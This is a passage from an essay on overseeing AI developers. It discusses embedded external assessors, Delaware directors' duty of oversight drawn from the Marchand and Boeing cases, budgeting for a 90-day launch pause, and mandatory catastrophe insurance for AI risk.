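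OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The arrangement could shorten the time it takes to detect a problem and to escalate it. An assessor who reads raw test results doesn't need a manager to pass them on, and has no bonus that depends on the launch. In the invoice example, an assessor could have gone to the directors on 16 February, more than two months before they learned of the fault. The arrangement also makes it riskier for a manager to soften bad news, because someone else may have seen the original results.

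But the assessors have less power than bank examiners. A bank examiner works for an agency that can fine a bank or restrict its business. METR can only write a report, and readers may not see the evidence that Anthropic has redacted. Even bank examiners can't always get problems fixed. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had detected many of its problems, but 31 of their findings were still unresolved when it failed.

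An assessor may also grow reluctant to offend the company that controls its access. Each developer decided whom to admit and on what terms, and an evaluator that lost access would lose much of its influence. Some of METR's published criticism has been harsh, which is encouraging, but the arrangements are only weeks old and no outsider has yet had to oppose a launch worth billions.

### What directors must do

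American courts can hold directors responsible for failing to oversee a company. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts developed this duty of oversight from a 1996 case, *Caremark*. For decades, shareholders who sued under it almost never won.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made directors' duty to monitor risk more practical. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Tests had found the bacteria in its factories well before the outbreak, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of it. The board had no food safety committee and did not require managers to report on the subject. The company argued that it had complied with food regulations. Delaware's Supreme Court said compliance was no substitute for an effort by the board to monitor a risk the court called "mission critical",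 and let the shareholder's case proceed. The case settled for $60 million.

A shareholder who brings such a case has to show either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system that would alert them to the danger, or that they had a system and consciously ignored its warnings. The shareholder must show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were neglecting their job, so a bad system or a foolish decision isn't enough. Because the suit is on the company's behalf, the shareholder usually has to persuade the court first that the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue.

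Boeing's shareholders overcame those obstacles in 2021, when a Delaware judge allowed their claim against the company's directors to proceed. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board didn't discuss it regularly, and the directors treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

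The doctrine mainly helps with escalation, because it gives directors a personal reason to insist that bad news reaches them. It can do little about what they then decide. The invoice company's directors had a working reporting channel, heard the warning and ordered a repair. They waited until the day before the results to hear the warning, but no court would call that delay bad faith.

Nobody has shown that *Marchand* made products safer. Boeing's board set up a safety committee in 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew off one of its airliners in flight because workers hadn't refitted four bolts. A company can satisfy much of the legal test with a committee, a schedule and good minutes. But food and aircraft companies that had none of these now have a strong reason to create them, and a scheduled meeting gives people a chance to raise warnings.

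The duty of oversight is probably growing stronger for AI developers. Successful claims have usually involved a breach of law, and until recently few laws governed how a company trained or released a model. California now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so directors who knowingly let a company ignore its framework are more exposed to claims than before. In 2023 a Delaware judge also held that senior officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. At Anthropic, these officers could include the Responsible Scaling Officer.

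### A pause with money behind it

Directors who hear a warning may still feel that they can't afford to act on it. Sharma proposes that before a board approves a launch, the company's finance chief should work out what a 90-day delay would involve, including the computing bills that would continue, the promises already made to customers, and the effect on cash, financial guidance and pay.

Suppose a developer expects a 90-day delay to reduce its revenue by $1.2 billion and its running costs by $0.3 billion. The delay would use up $0.9 billion, or 15 per cent of the company's $6 billion in cash, which would be painful but not dangerous. If an executive told the board that a pause would ruin the company, the directors could see from a document they already have that this was plainly wrong.

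The same exercise can reveal a real obstacle. If the company's lenders require it to keep at least $5.5 billion in the bank, it has only $0.5 billion to spare. At $10 million a day, it would break the loan agreement after 50 days. The board could renegotiate the loan or raise more money before the launch, but it would lack the time and bargaining power to do so during an argument about a dangerous model.

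Sharma calls 90 days "a stress test, not a universal standard". Money is one of three parts of the proposal, which also says that a board should write down who can pause a launch, on what evidence, and who can overrule that person. Anyone who overrules a pause would have to record their name and reasons before the release. If managers bypass the rules, the responsible committee should be told promptly, and there should be consequences.

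No company has published a trial of this, and cash solves only part of the problem. If the developer has a billion shares, the delay reduces its profit by 90 cents a share however much cash it holds. It will miss its forecast, and the executives will lose whatever they stood to gain by meeting it. A company could avoid that by leaving a new model out of its guidance until the model has passed its safety review, and by calculating bonuses as if a safety delay hadn't happened. Leaving the model out would mean giving investors a lower forecast than rivals do, which a company that needs to raise money may be unwilling to try.

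Anthropic's finances show how little a company's delay in responding to risk can depend on cash. It has about $200 billion, so if it lost an entire quarter's revenue of $17 billion and cut no spending, it would use up less than 9 per cent. In practice, postponing a launch would cost far less, because customers would go on paying for the existing models. Anthropic's spending commitments mean that it couldn't pause for years. But if it postponed a launch for three months, its executives would worry about the share price and their rivals, and a cash reserve wouldn't protect them from either.

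### Insurance

Insurance could make a developer pay now for the risk of a future catastrophe. Suppose a developer wants $5 billion of cover, and the insurer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent a year. The premium has to be at least $100 million a year. If a safeguard costing $40 million a year would halve the chance, the premium falls by $50 million. A manager who cares only about this year's profit would then install the safeguard, because it saves a net $10 million.

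Insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). A company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to be careful, an effect known as moral hazard. Insurers counter it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging riskier customers more, checking how customers behave, and refusing to cover the careless. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

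Insurers have reduced risk in some industries and failed to in others. They have spread good practice and audited their customers' precautions, but they have also underpriced risks to win business and encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information. Trout expects insurance to help least with faults like the invoice agent's, since customers who lose money will punish the developer anyway. Insurance can help more with catastrophes that harm people who never bought the product, because markets do little to discourage those and the founders of young companies tend to be too optimistic about them.

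But that is also where insurers have the least data. They base car premiums on millions of accidents, but there has never been an AI catastrophe on which to base a premium. If the insurer in the example had put the chance at 0.2 per cent, halving it would have saved the developer only $5 million in premiums, and the safeguard would have looked like a waste of $35 million. Insurers competing for a few rich customers would be tempted to believe the lower figure.

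Trout therefore doubts that the market will produce useful cover without help. He suggests a law requiring developers to insure specifically against catastrophes, preferably through one specialist insurer they own jointly. The law would also bar each developer from using an insurer it owns alone. Developers that share losses would have good reason to inspect one another's safeguards, but they would also have a reason to agree among themselves that the danger is small. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the idea, although other organisations paid for the research.
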